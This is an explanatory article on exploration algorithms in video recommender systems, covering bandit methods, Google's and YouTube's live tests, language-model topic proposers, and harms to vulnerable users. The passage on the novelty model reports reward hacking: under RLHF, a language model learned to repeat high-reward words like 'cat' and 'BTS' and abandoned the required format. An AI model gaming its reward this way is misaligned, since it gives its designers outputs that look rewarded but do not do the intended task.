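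Neither rule accounts for how much data an average is based on. An astronomy average based on 4 views counts as much as one based on 4,000, which is why *MaxInfoRL* (2024) classes both rules as undirected. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (2017) proves that under natural temperature schedules, the algorithm can keep choosing poor arms too often after it has estimated every average correctly, or it may commit to a poor arm early and never recover.

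These flaws matter less in practice than one might expect. In Kuleshov and Precup's simulations of the most popular algorithms, epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann sampling significantly outperformed the theoretically sound ones in most settings. Which method did best depended on the number of arms and the variability of the rewards. A better regret bound is therefore a weak reason to prefer one algorithm over another.

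### Adding a bonus for uncertainty

Upper confidence bound methods, or UCB, direct exploration towards items with little data. The system adds a bonus to each item's average and shows the item with the highest total. The bonus is large for items it has rarely shown and shrinks as views accumulate. One version is:

score = mean + 0.3 × √(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of videos the user has seen so far and n is the number on that topic. With t = 100, ln t is about 4.6, and the scores are:

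| Topic | Views (n) | Bonus | Score with watch fraction as reward | Score with welfare as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 87 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Dieting | 9 | 0.21 | **0.91** | −0.59 |
| Astronomy | 4 | 0.32 | 0.72 | **0.92** |

Astronomy gets the largest bonus in both cases because it has the fewest views. With watch fraction as the reward, the system still chooses dieting and, if the averages hold, shows about 160 more dieting videos in a row before astronomy's bonus grows enough for the system to show astronomy again. With welfare as the reward, the system chooses astronomy and would not show another dieting video in the user's lifetime.

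The 0.3 is also a choice. Textbook UCB1 uses about 1.41, and at that setting astronomy would win the next round by 1.92 to 1.71, even with watch fraction as the reward. But a larger bonus only delays the outcome, because the bonuses shrink as views accumulate and the averages eventually determine the winner.

UCB1 also shows that a regret guarantee can mean little for one person. Its proven upper bound on expected regret, as Kuleshov and Precup give it, is about 861 for this user after 100 videos. The worst possible feed, 100 astronomy videos, would have a regret of only 30 by watch fraction. The user would have to watch about 5,300 videos before the bound fell below the regret from watching the same number of astronomy videos. Bandit methods become practical for recommenders when they learn across many users.

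### LinUCB

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, introduced LinUCB to do this for the front page of Yahoo!. It describes each user and article by a list of numbers x, called features, such as age group or past reading. It assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of those features, estimates the weights θ from past responses, and scores each article as:

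score = x·θ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

The first term is the predicted reward, and the second is the uncertainty bonus, scaled by α. The matrix A records which kinds of users have already seen the article. It starts as the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and each view adds xxᵀ to it. After each choice, the system updates A and θ only for the article it showed.

A small example shows what the matrix does. Suppose the only features say whether the user is an adult, x = (1, 0), or a teenager, x = (0, 1). If 99 adults and no teenagers have seen a dieting article, the bonus is α/10 for the next adult and α for the next teenager. The teenager's bonus is ten times larger because the system has no data on how teenagers respond to the article. This is efficient if information is all that matters, but it means the system explores most on the groups it has the least data about, which may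 include the most vulnerable.

In a replay of 33 million recorded events, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored user features. Its reward was clicks, so its exploration bonus measured uncertainty about clicks.

*Online Matching* (Yi, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) explains why YouTube could not simply run LinUCB. The algorithm must score millions of fresh videos worth exploring, and each score requires inverting a matrix that changes with every new response. Many users also respond to the same video at once, so LinUCB has to process the updates one at a time. The paper's variant, Diag-LinUCB, groups users into clusters and keeps separate parameters for each cluster-video pair, which different machines can update independently.

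To shorten the list further, each cluster explores only videos close to its existing tastes, as measured by a model trained on past behaviour. This suits item exploration, such as finding an audience for a new comedy clip, much better than user exploration. A user who has watched only comedy might never get an astronomy video, because the system would rule it out before the bandit ran.

### Thompson sampling

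Thompson sampling uses random draws in place of a bonus. The method dates from 1933, and it took until 2012 for anyone to prove that its regret grows logarithmically. Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, set out the steps:

1. Keep a probability distribution over the possible values of each item's reward, given the data so far.
2. When a user arrives, draw one plausible set of values from it.
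3. Show the item that would be best if the drawn values were true.
4. Observe the response and update the distribution.

An item with little data has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes high enough for the system to recommend it. Suppose the standard deviation of the system's estimate is 0.10 for dieting's watch fraction and 0.15 for astronomy's. Astronomy's draw then beats dieting's about 5% of the time. As the data build up, the distributions narrow and this happens less often. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) attributes the method's wide use to its efficiency on a broad range of problems, including recommendation.

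If the distributions are too narrow, the system stops exploring too early, and if they are too wide, it wastes people's time. Engineers can't compute exact distributions for large neural networks, so they approximate them. Riquelme and colleagues tested many approximations and found that several methods that work well on fixed datasets did poorly when each decision affected the next batch of data. In that setting, a wrong estimate leads to a poor choice, which produces data that doesn't correct the estimate.

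### The neural linear bandit

The neural linear bandit was one of the more robust options in that comparison and also one of the simpler ones. It puts a Bayesian linear regression on top of a neural network's last layer. The network is good at finding useful features, which a linear model is bad at, but it estimates uncertainty poorly. The regression captures uncertainty by yielding a distribution over its weights instead of a single best estimate.

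Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, built a version for the ranking stage of one of the largest short-video platforms. It works as follows:

1. The network learns as usual to predict whether a user will finish a video. Its last layer turns each pairing of a user with a video into 128 numbers, φ.
2. As the system processes the log, it adds φφᵀ to a matrix A for every example, much as LinUCB does. It inverts the matrix once at the end of each training run, which avoids doing this expensive step after every response.
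3. When a user arrives, it computes a mean score and a variance for each candidate, where the variance is σ²φᵀA⁻¹φ.
4. It draws a score for each candidate from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, converts the draw to a probability between 0 and 1, and ranks the candidates by the result.

The variance is large when φ is unlike anything in the training data. Because finishing a video is a yes-or-no outcome, an exact fit would have required a new calculation over all past data at every step. Su and colleagues instead used the network's existing prediction as the mean. They set σ² to 10 after comparing the variances with the disagreement among five separately trained networks, which measures uncertainty more reliably but takes too much computation to run all the time.

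A familiar video might have a predicted completion rate of 60% and an unfamiliar one 50%. If the standard deviations of their scores before conversion to rates are 0.1 and 1, respectively, the unfamiliar video ranks higher in about 35% of draws, whereas a purely exploitative system would always rank it lower.

Su and colleagues found that this uncertainty was higher for fresh and less popular videos but about the same for light and heavy users. The method therefore leans towards item exploration, though the number of topics people engaged with also rose in the live test. It also takes φ as given, so if the network has learned to represent an extreme dieting video much like an ordinary cooking video, the calculated uncertainty about the dieting video will be low even if the system has little data on it. Because the reward is completion, a harmful video counts as a success if people watch it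 to the end.

### Google's three methods for finding new interests

The 2021 Google study by Chen and colleagues used three methods designed for user exploration. The recommender gives each of 10 million items a probability based on how well the item matches the user's history. It recommends the most probable items and chooses the rest by Boltzmann sampling, which draws items at random according to those probabilities. The three methods change how the system learns the probabilities.

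**Entropy regularization** rewards the system for spreading its probabilities out. Entropy is a measure of that spread:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … )

Probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% have an entropy of 0.39, while three equal probabilities have the maximum, 1.10. During training the system maximizes its expected reward plus α times the entropy, so a larger α makes it choose more evenly. This is the "even spread" that made feeds more varied without helping people find new interests. Chen and colleagues also tried an extreme setting, α = 10. Topic diversity rose from 0.784 to 0.909, but serendipity fell from 0.037 to 0.021 because the varied items were often irrelevant.

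**The multiplier** is the fourfold reward described earlier, for items the user enjoys from a topic outside their recent history. Any constant above 1 works the same way. A more common approach in reinforcement learning is to add a flat bonus for anything new. The table compares the multiplier with a flat bonus of 0.5, taking watch fraction as the reward and treating astronomy and dieting as new:

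| Item | Original reward | With flat bonus of 0.5 | With multiplier of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topic, ignored by the user | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Familiar comedy | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Astronomy | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.60 |
| Dieting | 0.70 | 1.20 | 2.80 |

The flat bonus gives the system a reward of 0.50 for showing people things they ignore, which is most of what it would get for a comedy video they enjoy. A system trained this way could fill feeds with new but irrelevant items. The multiplier is safer because it gives no reward for an ignored item, since four times zero is zero, and a larger reward the better the user responds.

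But the multiplier is safer only against irrelevant recommendations. It favors harmful but engaging topics more than the flat bonus does. Dieting outscores astronomy by 0.30 under the flat bonus and by 1.20 under the multiplier. The study's reward also includes a discounted share of the user's later responses, so if a first dieting video leads to a long run of viewing, the video gets credit for the run, and the system multiplies that credit by four. Using a welfare measure as the reward would fix much of this, but the formula gives a reward of zero to any item without a positive response, so a designer who wanted to penalize harmful discoveries would have to allow negative rewards.

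The definition of "new" also needs care. Chen and colleagues tried comparing each item with the user's past day, week and year, and the share of examples that earned the multiplier fell from 36% to 19% to 12%. They chose the one-week window for the live test because it gave the highest serendipity. Under that rule, however, a topic counts as new again once the user has left it alone for eight days, so the system could earn the extra reward by drawing someone back to dieting videos they had deliberately stopped watching. Multiplying the reward for unfamiliar creators, instead of unfamiliar topics, made no difference to user enjoyment in a live test.

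**The marker** helps the system keep track of what it has found. The recommender reads a user's history one event at a time and updates its representation of the user after each. Chen and colleagues attached a yes-or-no marker to every event, showing whether the item both came from a new topic and got a good response from the user. On its own, the marker barely changed serendipity (0.038, against 0.037 for the unmodified system). Combined with the multiplier, it raised serendipity from 0.044 to 0.046. Measurements inside the network suggest this is because, with the marker, the network responded slightly more to surprising events and about 11% less to ordinary ones.

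This helps keep a new interest in astronomy from being outweighed by hundreds of comedy views. It would also give a first dieting video too much influence on the recommendations that follow, so a platform that adopts the marker has a greater need for the safeguards against repetition covered later.

### Language models that propose new interests

All the methods so far learn from the platform's own log, which contains little information about topics a user has never seen. A language model is trained on text from outside the platform, so it can suggest, for example, that someone who likes visual effects might enjoy films about space.

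*User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google does this on a short-video platform with billions of users. The system sorts videos into clusters by topic and represents each user by two clusters from their recent history. A language model, called the novelty model, predicts a new cluster the user might like. Running it on every visit would take too much computation, so Google computes the predictions for every pair of clusters in advance and looks them up when a user arrives. An ordinary recommender then picks videos from the predicted cluster.

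Some of the novelty model's proposals had no sensible connection to the user's interests. Google had trained the model on fewer than 8,000 examples, but the researchers worried that adding more would reinforce the old feedback loop, since the model already had a 40% chance of repeating its training data. They then tried reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of making chatbots more helpful. After 5,000 steps, the share of answers in the correct format had fallen from over 99% to 2%. The model had also learned that words like "cat", "BTS" and "toys" earned high rewards, and it proposed them constantly.

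Splitting the job between two models worked. The novelty model is unchanged but produces five times as many proposals as the platform needs, at a high temperature to make them varied. A second language model, the alignment model, scores the proposals and keeps the best. It learns from how large numbers of users with similar histories responded to earlier proposals. For example, among people who watch photography, visual effects and dog videos, the feedback favoured wildlife documentaries over boats. In live tests, the filter slightly reduced novelty, but people enjoyed more of what they saw and engaged with more topics.

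"Alignment" here means predicting the positive playback rate, a measure of engagement. The filter will therefore remove a boat video that bores people, but not a dieting video that they watch. Averaging over many users makes the scores less noisy, but it also hides any small group for whom a topic is harmful. Since heavy users supply more of the feedback, the filter probably reflects their tastes more than other people's.

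*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that reads a much longer viewing history and writes the user's interests in ordinary language. For each interest, the model also writes three "creative and exploratory" ones that are related but new. On each request, the system randomly picks one existing interest and one exploratory interest and searches for videos that match. A safety classifier checks the text, and if it flags something, the system goes back to the user's previous list. Of the papers on language-model systems covered here, only this one describes a safety check on the proposed topics. The classifier can catch a topic like extreme dieting if it recognizes the wording, but a harmless phrase such as "healthy eating" could still lead to harmful videos.

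The ranking stage placed videos from the exploratory suggestions lower, so the platform showed them 40.91% less often than videos found through existing interests. When people did see them, they were 13.6% more likely to watch. The researchers take this as a sign that the ranking stage scores new interests too low. That may be right, but it may also have filtered out all but the best of these videos. A larger model wrote more creative suggestions, but Google used the smallest one to save time and money. Its creativity scores stayed slightly below those of the model used to train it.

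Other recent work gives language models different roles:

- *FlexRec* (2026) trains a recommender to follow a need stated in words. One prompt asks it to maximize viewing time, and another asks for niche topics the user hasn't tried that "could enrich their experience". An instruction like this is easy for outsiders to read and debate, though it doesn't show that the results enrich anyone.
- *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) uses a language model to describe users and video categories, and passes the descriptions to a bandit. In its test on short-video data, a recommendation succeeded only if the user watched for more than twice the video's length. It would be hard to design a reward that favoured compulsive replaying more directly.

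There is also evidence that language models can narrow what a platform shows. *When LLM-Inferred User Context Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (2026) compared profiles written by a language model with profiles computed directly from viewing data. The written profiles made each user's list about 4% more varied, but the share of the catalogue recommended to at least one user fell by about 80%. They also favoured more popular items, and different users' lists became more alike. A platform that relies on a language model for user exploration will therefore probably need a separate method for item exploration.

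### How the methods compare

Besides the reward, three practical matters should decide the choice: how much data a method needs, how well the platform can control the risk, and how easily it can log the probability of each choice. The last is easy to overlook. To estimate from old logs how a new policy would have done, analysts give each recorded response a weight:

weight = probability under the new policy / probability under the old policy

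If the old policy showed astronomy one time in 30 and the new one would show it one time in 10, each recorded astronomy view counts three times. Chen and colleagues use the same ratio of new to old probability to train their recommender on data from older versions. The calculation fails if nobody recorded the old probability, or if it was zero.

| Method | Data needs | Control over risk | Logging probabilities |
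|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | An average for each item | Exploration never exceeds ε, but it picks blindly within the pool | Very easy: ε/K for each item other than the favourite |
| Boltzmann sampling | A score for each item | Low-scoring items become rare, but the temperature is hard to set | Easy: the formula gives the probability |
| UCB and LinUCB | View counts, plus user features for LinUCB | Seeks out the items and groups with the least data | Poor: the choice is fixed, so every probability is 0 or 1 |
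| Thompson sampling and the neural linear bandit | A distribution over rewards, and a large log for the neural version | Tries uncertain items less often as evidence against them grows, if the uncertainty is accurate | Moderate: the system must estimate it by repeating the draw many times |
| Google's multiplier and marker | Long histories and reliable topic labels | Avoids irrelevant items but amplifies harmful ones that engage | Easy for items drawn at random, not for the fixed top choices |
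| Language-model proposals | Few examples for the proposals, many responses for the filter | People can read and screen the topics before anyone sees a video | Easy for a random pick from a list, hard for the whole system |

UCB does poorly in the last column, which is why Li, Chu and colleagues evaluated LinUCB on traffic from a period when Yahoo! had chosen articles at random. In every row, the ease of logging applies only to the exploration step. On a large platform, a ranker and several filters act afterwards, so the platform should record both the probability that the algorithm proposes an item and the probability that a user sees it, which can be very different.

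None of these methods separates harmful unfamiliar topics from good ones unless the reward does. Some bandit algorithms add explicit safety constraints (covered in the section on limiting harm), but the basic versions explore whatever the platform makes available. The language-model approach is easier to screen for harm, because a reviewer can read a list of proposed topics much faster than watch the videos.

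A sensible design for user exploration would have a language model propose topics and a filter choose among them. The filter would be trained on survey answers instead of playback. Thompson sampling could then pick individual videos within each topic. The platform should also choose a small, fixed share of recommendations at random from a screened pool. These will be the least relevant recommendations in the feed, but the platform will know their exact probabilities and get data on items that the other methods would skip.

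## Deciding how much to explore, and for whom

Every algorithm in the previous section has a setting for how much it explores, such as ε, the temperature or the size of the uncertainty bonus. Bandit theory suggests values, but they depend on things no platform knows in advance. A platform therefore has to try an amount of exploration on real users and measure the results. Measuring them is difficult because the drawbacks appear within days, while much of the benefit comes later and goes to people outside the test.

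### Why ordinary A/B tests miss the benefit

In an ordinary A/B test, a platform randomly splits its users into two groups, changes the system for one group and compares the two. Su and colleagues note that tests of exploration often show neutral or negative results, which they attribute partly to this design.

The treatment and control groups share one catalogue. Suppose exploration leads the treatment group to a good astronomy video by an unknown creator. The main recommender then starts showing it to the control group too, whose users enjoy it without having sat through the failures. The groups also share a training log, so data from exploration improves the model for everyone. If 5% of users explore the whole catalogue, each new video gets only a twentieth of the exploratory views it would get if everyone explored, which may be too few for it to find an audience.

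The solution is to split the content as well as the users. For example, the platform might assign 5% of users and 5% of videos to the treatment, and another 5% of each to the control. Users see only the videos in their own group, so discoveries can't leak between groups, and each new video gets as much exploration as it would after a full launch. All of a creator's videos go to the same group. Both groups of users have a smaller catalogue than other users during the test (a later section covers the ethics of tests that give some people a worse service).

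Counting views would still favour exploration unfairly, because exploring a video means showing it to more people. Su and colleagues therefore stop exploring a video once it has a set number of positive interactions. They count only the interactions it gets after that, when it has to compete with everything else.

### What exploration gained on Google's platforms

In one of several influential live tests that Google published between 2021 and 2024, Su and colleagues reserved some slots on a short-video platform for new and rarely watched videos. The control side had no deliberate exploration. The number of videos that passed 100 positive interactions within seven days was 119.4% higher on the treatment side than on the control side, and the number that passed 1,000 was 58.5% higher. Over three months, the numbers passing 10,000, 1 million and 10 million were higher by 48.2%, 51.0% and 53.8%.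 Exploration therefore found future hits as well as modest successes. The gap between the two sides also widened over time, because creators on the treatment side made more videos that did well.

To test whether viewers benefit from a larger catalogue, Su and colleagues hid a random part of it from 5% of traffic for four weeks and compared the results with another 5%. Each user lost a different selection, so no video disappeared for everyone, and the system retrieved extra candidates so that the ranker had as many to choose from as before. The number of "satisfied daily active users" fell significantly at every size of cut, roughly in proportion to the cut, and the loss grew over the four weeks. The researchers infer that a larger catalogue would satisfy more users, though they warn that the effect may level off.

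That inference is weaker than the result itself, because the test removed videos of every kind, including established favourites, and losing those probably hurts more than gaining the same number of newly discovered videos helps. Two other tests in the paper give more direct evidence. In a six-week test, the neural linear bandit steadily raised the number of satisfied daily users, and people engaged with 1.25% more topics. Another test kept separate training logs for users with and without exploration, trained a model on each log, and then used both models to serve other users without exploration. The model trained on exploratory data produced more satisfied users, and the difference grew over three months.

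Chen and colleagues (2021) link user exploration to how often people visit. They define casual users as people who were active on one to four of the past 14 days. Significantly more of these users became regular "core" users with the multiplier and the marker together than with the multiplier alone. The researchers credit serendipity, in line with the live tests described earlier. Their explanation is reasonable, but it rests on comparing a handful of algorithms, and the test of the marker had run for only two weeks.

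### What it cost

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Fresh Content Needs More Attention*, gave one slot to new and rarely watched content for a month. Total viewing time fell by 0.12%, while time spent on small creators' content rose by 5.5%. Up to 7.2% more items reached a given number of daily views, and creators uploaded more as the month went on.

YouTube's Online Matching system explores on a small part of its traffic and gives everyone else the best of what it finds. Yi and colleagues report that when 1% of traffic explored, satisfied engagement fell by 0.16% for users in that traffic and rose by 0.08% for everyone else. When 2% explored a pool three times as large, it fell by 0.19% and rose by 0.15%. Averaged over all users, the larger version lost about 0.004% and gained about 0.147%, nearly 40 times as much. In a comparison lasting several weeks, the number of daily users rose by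 0.04%, or 400,000 people for every billion. YouTube frequently reshuffled which traffic explored, so the same people did not keep bearing the loss.

The 1% and 2% are shares of traffic, not the share of one person's feed that is exploratory. If 2% of users get one exploratory video on each page of 20, exploration makes up 5% of those users' feeds but averages 0.1% across the platform. Two companies that say they "explore 2%" may therefore be doing very different things. These tests mostly compare some exploration with none, so they show that the benefits of a small amount can outweigh the losses, but not which amount is best.

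### Getting more out of less exploration

Much of the work since 2025 has tried to get the benefit with fewer wasted views. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, added a filter to a large short-video system at Google. It withholds a new video from a user when:

predicted satisfaction of this user < μ − 2σ

Here μ is the estimated share of viewers the video satisfies, and σ is the uncertainty in that estimate. Suppose a video has satisfied 6 of its first 10 viewers, and the system started by treating every satisfaction rate as equally likely. The cutoff is about 0.31, so a user with a predicted satisfaction of 0.45 still sees the video. After it has satisfied 180 of 300 viewers, the rate is the same but the uncertainty is much smaller. The cutoff rises to 0.54, so the system stops showing the video to that user and seeks users with higher predicted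 satisfaction. In the live test, exploratory views fell by 20%, but the pool of videos the main system could recommend grew by 10%. Two measures of satisfaction rose by 50% and 40%.

The filter compares a person's predicted satisfaction with the video's satisfaction rate across viewers, so it can let through videos that probably won't satisfy that person. For example, a video that satisfies only 10% of viewers can still reach someone with a predicted satisfaction of 12%.

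Another approach is to fix the predictions that make exploration necessary. At Pinterest, Gudmundsson and colleagues randomly hid items' past engagement figures from the ranking model during training, so it relied more on the items' content. A model that no longer underrates new items shows more of them without deliberate exploration, so short-term losses are smaller. *ConAlign* (2026) describes a similar correction at Kuaishou for interests that biased training had suppressed. In a test on 10% of traffic, people's viewing became more varied and daily users rose by 0.069% (confidence interval 0.01% to 0.13%).

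Pinterest also decided against splitting both users and content. Its researchers say that dividing images, videos and products across several services costs too much, and that a test on a fraction of the catalogue can't accurately measure how users would respond to all of it. They add that a smaller catalogue makes the service worse, which Google's catalogue-removal test supports, and that this limits how many tests can run at once. Pinterest instead runs ordinary A/B tests and counts positive interactions with items that have not yet had enough exposure to judge. Some benefit can still leak to the control group, but that would make exploration look less effective than it is, and the researchers found little leakage. The split experiment is better for establishing that exploration works at all, while Pinterest's measure is more practical for week-to-week adjustments.

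### What "satisfied" leaves out

Su and colleagues used a model to predict how most of their "satisfied" users would have answered a satisfaction survey if asked. Such predictions are probably least reliable where exploration happens, as discussed in the section on welfare. The other results rely on engagement and return visits, which have limits also discussed there.

None of the headline results measures exposure to harm. An extreme dieting video that passes 100 positive interactions adds one to Google's count of successes, just as an astronomy video does. YouTube screened videos for safety before exploring them, but that doesn't show what got through. When the number of newly successful videos more than doubles, the number of harmful ones could double as well, or it could fall if the screening is good. The same experiment could settle this if reviewers rated a random sample of successful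 videos from the treatment and control groups. The tests show that modest exploration sacrifices little engagement and helps new content, but its safety will remain unknown until a platform does such a review.

### When a user has had enough

Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, give a name to the point where more exploration stops helping. A user has reached exploration saturation when:

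change in expected utility / change in exploration ≤ 0

Researchers used existing records of film ratings and music listening to test whether more varied recommendation lists were better at including what each user chose next. Four standard recommenders produced the lists. As variety increased, the benefit usually levelled off, became erratic or turned negative, and this happened at lower levels of variety for people with short histories. The researchers conclude that using one exploration level for everyone burdens some users more than others.

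The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The people in the records never saw these lists, and a list of unfamiliar music will rarely contain the song someone went on to play unprompted, even if they would have loved everything on it. The method also counts a user as saturated at the first increase in exploration that brings no improvement. If the scores were pure chance, half of all users would appear saturated at the first increase and five-sixths by the second. Short histories give noisier scores, so chance could explain part of the difference between the groups.

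*Exploration on Demand* (2025) found a similar pattern using a language model as the judge. For users with 50 past items, the model preferred the exploratory list in 72.7% and 60.8% of comparisons at two settings. For users with 10, it preferred the list without exploration in 51.7% and 62.3%. These are not users' own judgments, and 51.7% is close to chance. Chen and colleagues' finding about casual users, based on real behaviour, suggests that people who visit rarely can benefit from discovery when the recommendations are good. A platform should therefore find each user's limit by gradually raising the share of exploratory items and asking the user about them, instead of assuming that a short history means a low tolerance.

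### Showing something safe beside the experiment

A failed recommendation does less harm when there is a better one next to it. The mixed policy of Besbes and colleagues shows one popular item and one niche item until the estimated probability that the user loves the niche falls below its starting value, and then shows two popular items.

Suppose one user in a hundred loves the niche. In the model, that user picks the niche item almost every time, while anyone else picks it about 9% of the time. The system's estimated probability that the user loves the niche therefore rises from 1% to 10% after one niche pick, 55% after two and 93% after three. If the user picks the popular item or nothing, the estimate drops to almost zero and the experiment ends. The average user who doesn't love the niche sees only about 1.1 mixed screens.

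Each mixed screen lowers expected engagement by 10.6%, so the total cost depends on how far ahead the platform looks:

| Screens the platform looks ahead (approximate) | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 10 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 100 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 1,000 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A company that judges exploration by its effect on the next screen will reject a policy that has almost no downside over a few months. But this calculation covers only one niche, and trying a hundred would take about 110 mixed screens, which is a noticeable burden. The policy also drops a niche after one refusal, although a real user may skip an astronomy video because they are tired. And it only works on screens that offer a choice. In an app that plays one video at a time, the user can only watch the exploratory video or swipe.

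### Who should get less exploration, or safer exploration

Exploration can benefit users on average while making some of them worse off. In an invented example, one exploratory video in ten gives the user a new interest, worth +5, and the other nine bore them slightly, at −0.2 each. One video in 1,000 also does harm worth −50, so the expected value per video is +0.27. If the chance of harm is one in 100 for someone recovering from an eating disorder, the expected value for that person is −0.18. If such people are 2% of users, the average is still +0.26, so the policy would look successful in a test on the whole population.

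Minors and people in distress may be more likely to come to harm or suffer more from it, which is a reason to give them a smaller exploration share. The reason to explore less with new accounts is that the system has little data on what those users like, so more of its recommendations will miss, and it can't yet detect whether they are vulnerable. But nearly everything it shows a new account is exploration by definition, so exploring less can only mean starting with items that most people like and that reviewers have checked, and leaving the newest uploads for later.

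Reducing the share of exploration can backfire for people in distress. If someone's feed is already full of videos about despair, a system that stops exploring will keep recommending them. This person needs unfamiliar material, but from a safer pool. In the example, if screening cuts the chance of harm from one in 100 to one in 1,000, the expected value goes back up to +0.27 with no change in the share. A safer pool is also the better choice when the platform has to guess from viewing habits who is vulnerable, because a person it wrongly classes as distressed loses little by getting well-checked astronomy videos.

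The live results aren't enough to determine how large these differences should be. The headline figures include no separate results for minors or people in distress, and Ayiku and colleagues grouped users only by the length of their history.

### Who explores instead

If a platform exempts some users from exploration, others may have to see more of it. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which new items compete only with each other for a dedicated amount of traffic. If that amount is fixed and all users are equally active, exempting a fraction s of them raises everyone else's exploration share from e to e/(1 − s). For example, exempting a fifth of users would raise a 5% share to 6.25%.

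YouTube's figures give this objection some support. In a second use of Online Matching, 6% of traffic explored a slightly smaller pool, and engagement in that traffic fell by 0.05%, compared with 0.19% when 2% explored. Multiplying the loss by the share of traffic gives about the same total in both cases (0.003% and 0.004%), but three times as many people shared it in the second use. Yi and colleagues explain that the algorithm finds the good videos faster with more users. The two set-ups differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive evidence for spreading exploration widely.

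However, the same share of exploration burdens some users more than others. For most adults, going from 5% to 6.25% means a few more dull videos, which is worth accepting to keep someone else from serious harm. Exempt users can still benefit from other people's exploration, as users of a system without exploration did in Google's test with separate training logs. But they benefit only to the extent that the groups have similar tastes. Data from adults is little help in predicting which new videos suit a 13-year-old, so an exempt group will still need some exploration of its own, from the safer pool.

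A platform can also start with an audience that has more reason to be interested. *SocRipple* (2025) proposes showing a new video first to the creator's friends and followers, then to a wider audience with related interests. Followers have chosen the creator, which is closer to consent than being shown a stranger's video. But this approach gives little help to a newcomer without followers, and the followers of an extreme dieting channel may be the people the platform should protect.

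### Pressure from rival platforms

A platform that wants to explore for its users' benefit may worry that they will leave for a competitor in the meantime. *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) models this with one user and one or two platforms. A "myopic" algorithm always makes the best next recommendation it can, while a "forward-looking" one also recommends niche content to learn what the user likes.

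A platform with no rival can make the user wait for the benefits of exploration. With two platforms, the user can switch at any moment, so each has to match its exploration to the user's patience instead of its own. As a result, both recommend niche content less often. If the user cares only about the next item, the best strategy is not to explore.

This doesn't make monopoly better for users. When users are much less patient than the company, a monopolist's forward-looking algorithm recommends so much niche content that users would be better off with the myopic one. Under competition, the forward-looking algorithm always benefits users, though companies may have less reason to pay for it and so explore less.

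The model leaves out learning across users, so it applies to user exploration but not to finding an audience for new items. In the model, users also choose rationally between platforms. Real people may instead drift to whichever app is hardest to put down, in which case competition would reward platforms for impulsive viewing. A minimum standard for exploration on all platforms would reduce the disadvantage a platform faces when it explores more than its rivals.

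### How creators respond

Creators adapt to the way a platform learns, and this affects what there is to explore. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, study a model in which creators choose how much effort to put into each new piece of content. A creator earns 1 each time the platform recommends them and pays a cost of effort raised to the power c. The platform has to decide whom to recommend before it knows how good the latest content is, so it relies on the creator's record. For one standard learning algorithm, and far from the end of the game, the researchers prove that:

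effort ≤ [η(1 − γ)β / (1 − β)]^(1/(c − 1))

The learning rate η sets how strongly past results affect the next recommendation, γ is the probability of picking a creator at random, and β is how much creators value the next round compared with this one. With c = 2, β = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, the limit on effort is 8.1 × η. Standard algorithms lower η over time, roughly as 1/√t, so effort can be at most about 0.08 after 10,000 rounds and about 0.008 after a million. A good video takes effort now but hardly changes a long record, so the effort stops being worthwhile for the creator.

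More random exploration lowers the limit on creators' effort further. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts it from 8.1 × η to 4.5 × η, because more of a creator's audience then arrives regardless of effort. Actual effort may not fall by the same proportion, since this is only an upper limit, but the result suggests that exploration could reduce creators' effort in a way that a test on viewers would not detect.

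The proposed remedy is to stop recommending any creator whose work ever falls below a quality threshold. The threshold has to be just under (β/P)^(1/c), where P is the number of creators, because above that level creators would rather lose their audience than do the work. With the same β and c, that limit is about 0.30 for 10 creators and 0.09 for 100. Creators then keep their effort at the threshold until the final round. Another version sets a separate standard for each creator, which encourages them to specialize and better serves users with different tastes.

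A real platform could not adopt this rule as it stands. The proof assumes that the platform observes the quality of all content, including content it never recommended, and the researchers leave the more realistic case open. Permanent exclusion after one failure would also be harsh when quality scores are noisy. If the platform measured quality by watch fraction, the threshold could remove an astronomy channel and keep a dieting one.

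The live tests show no collapse in effort so far. Creators uploaded more when exploration gave them an audience, and about 50% more videos became large successes. But those tests lasted at most three months and measured success by interactions, so a slow decline in care could have gone unnoticed. Platforms already limit the free exposure a careless upload can get. Pinterest stops exploring an item once even an optimistic estimate of its engagement rate is too low, which is a much milder penalty than banning the creator. Basing that cutoff on survey answers or reviewers' ratings would give creators a reason to make things people are glad to have watched.

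## Limiting harm in what is shown for the first time

Many exploratory items are new uploads, which are also the items moderators know least about. According to a report on content moderation by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, a platform usually starts by comparing a post with databases of known prohibited material. If nothing matches, other users can typically see the post within seconds. After that, a classifier (a model that predicts whether an item breaks a rule) or people who have already seen the post may flag it, and human moderators review flagged posts, usually after a delay. Platforms therefore rely partly on the first viewers of a harmful video to detect it.

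### The arithmetic of screening

In a hypothetical example, people upload 10 million videos a day, and one in 1,000 is harmful. A classifier checks every upload and catches 90% of the 10,000 harmful ones, so it misses 1,000. If the platform explores by showing each new video to 500 people, the missed videos produce 500,000 harmful views a day. If it shows each video to only 50 people before a second check, and that check catches every remaining harmful video, the total falls to 50,000.

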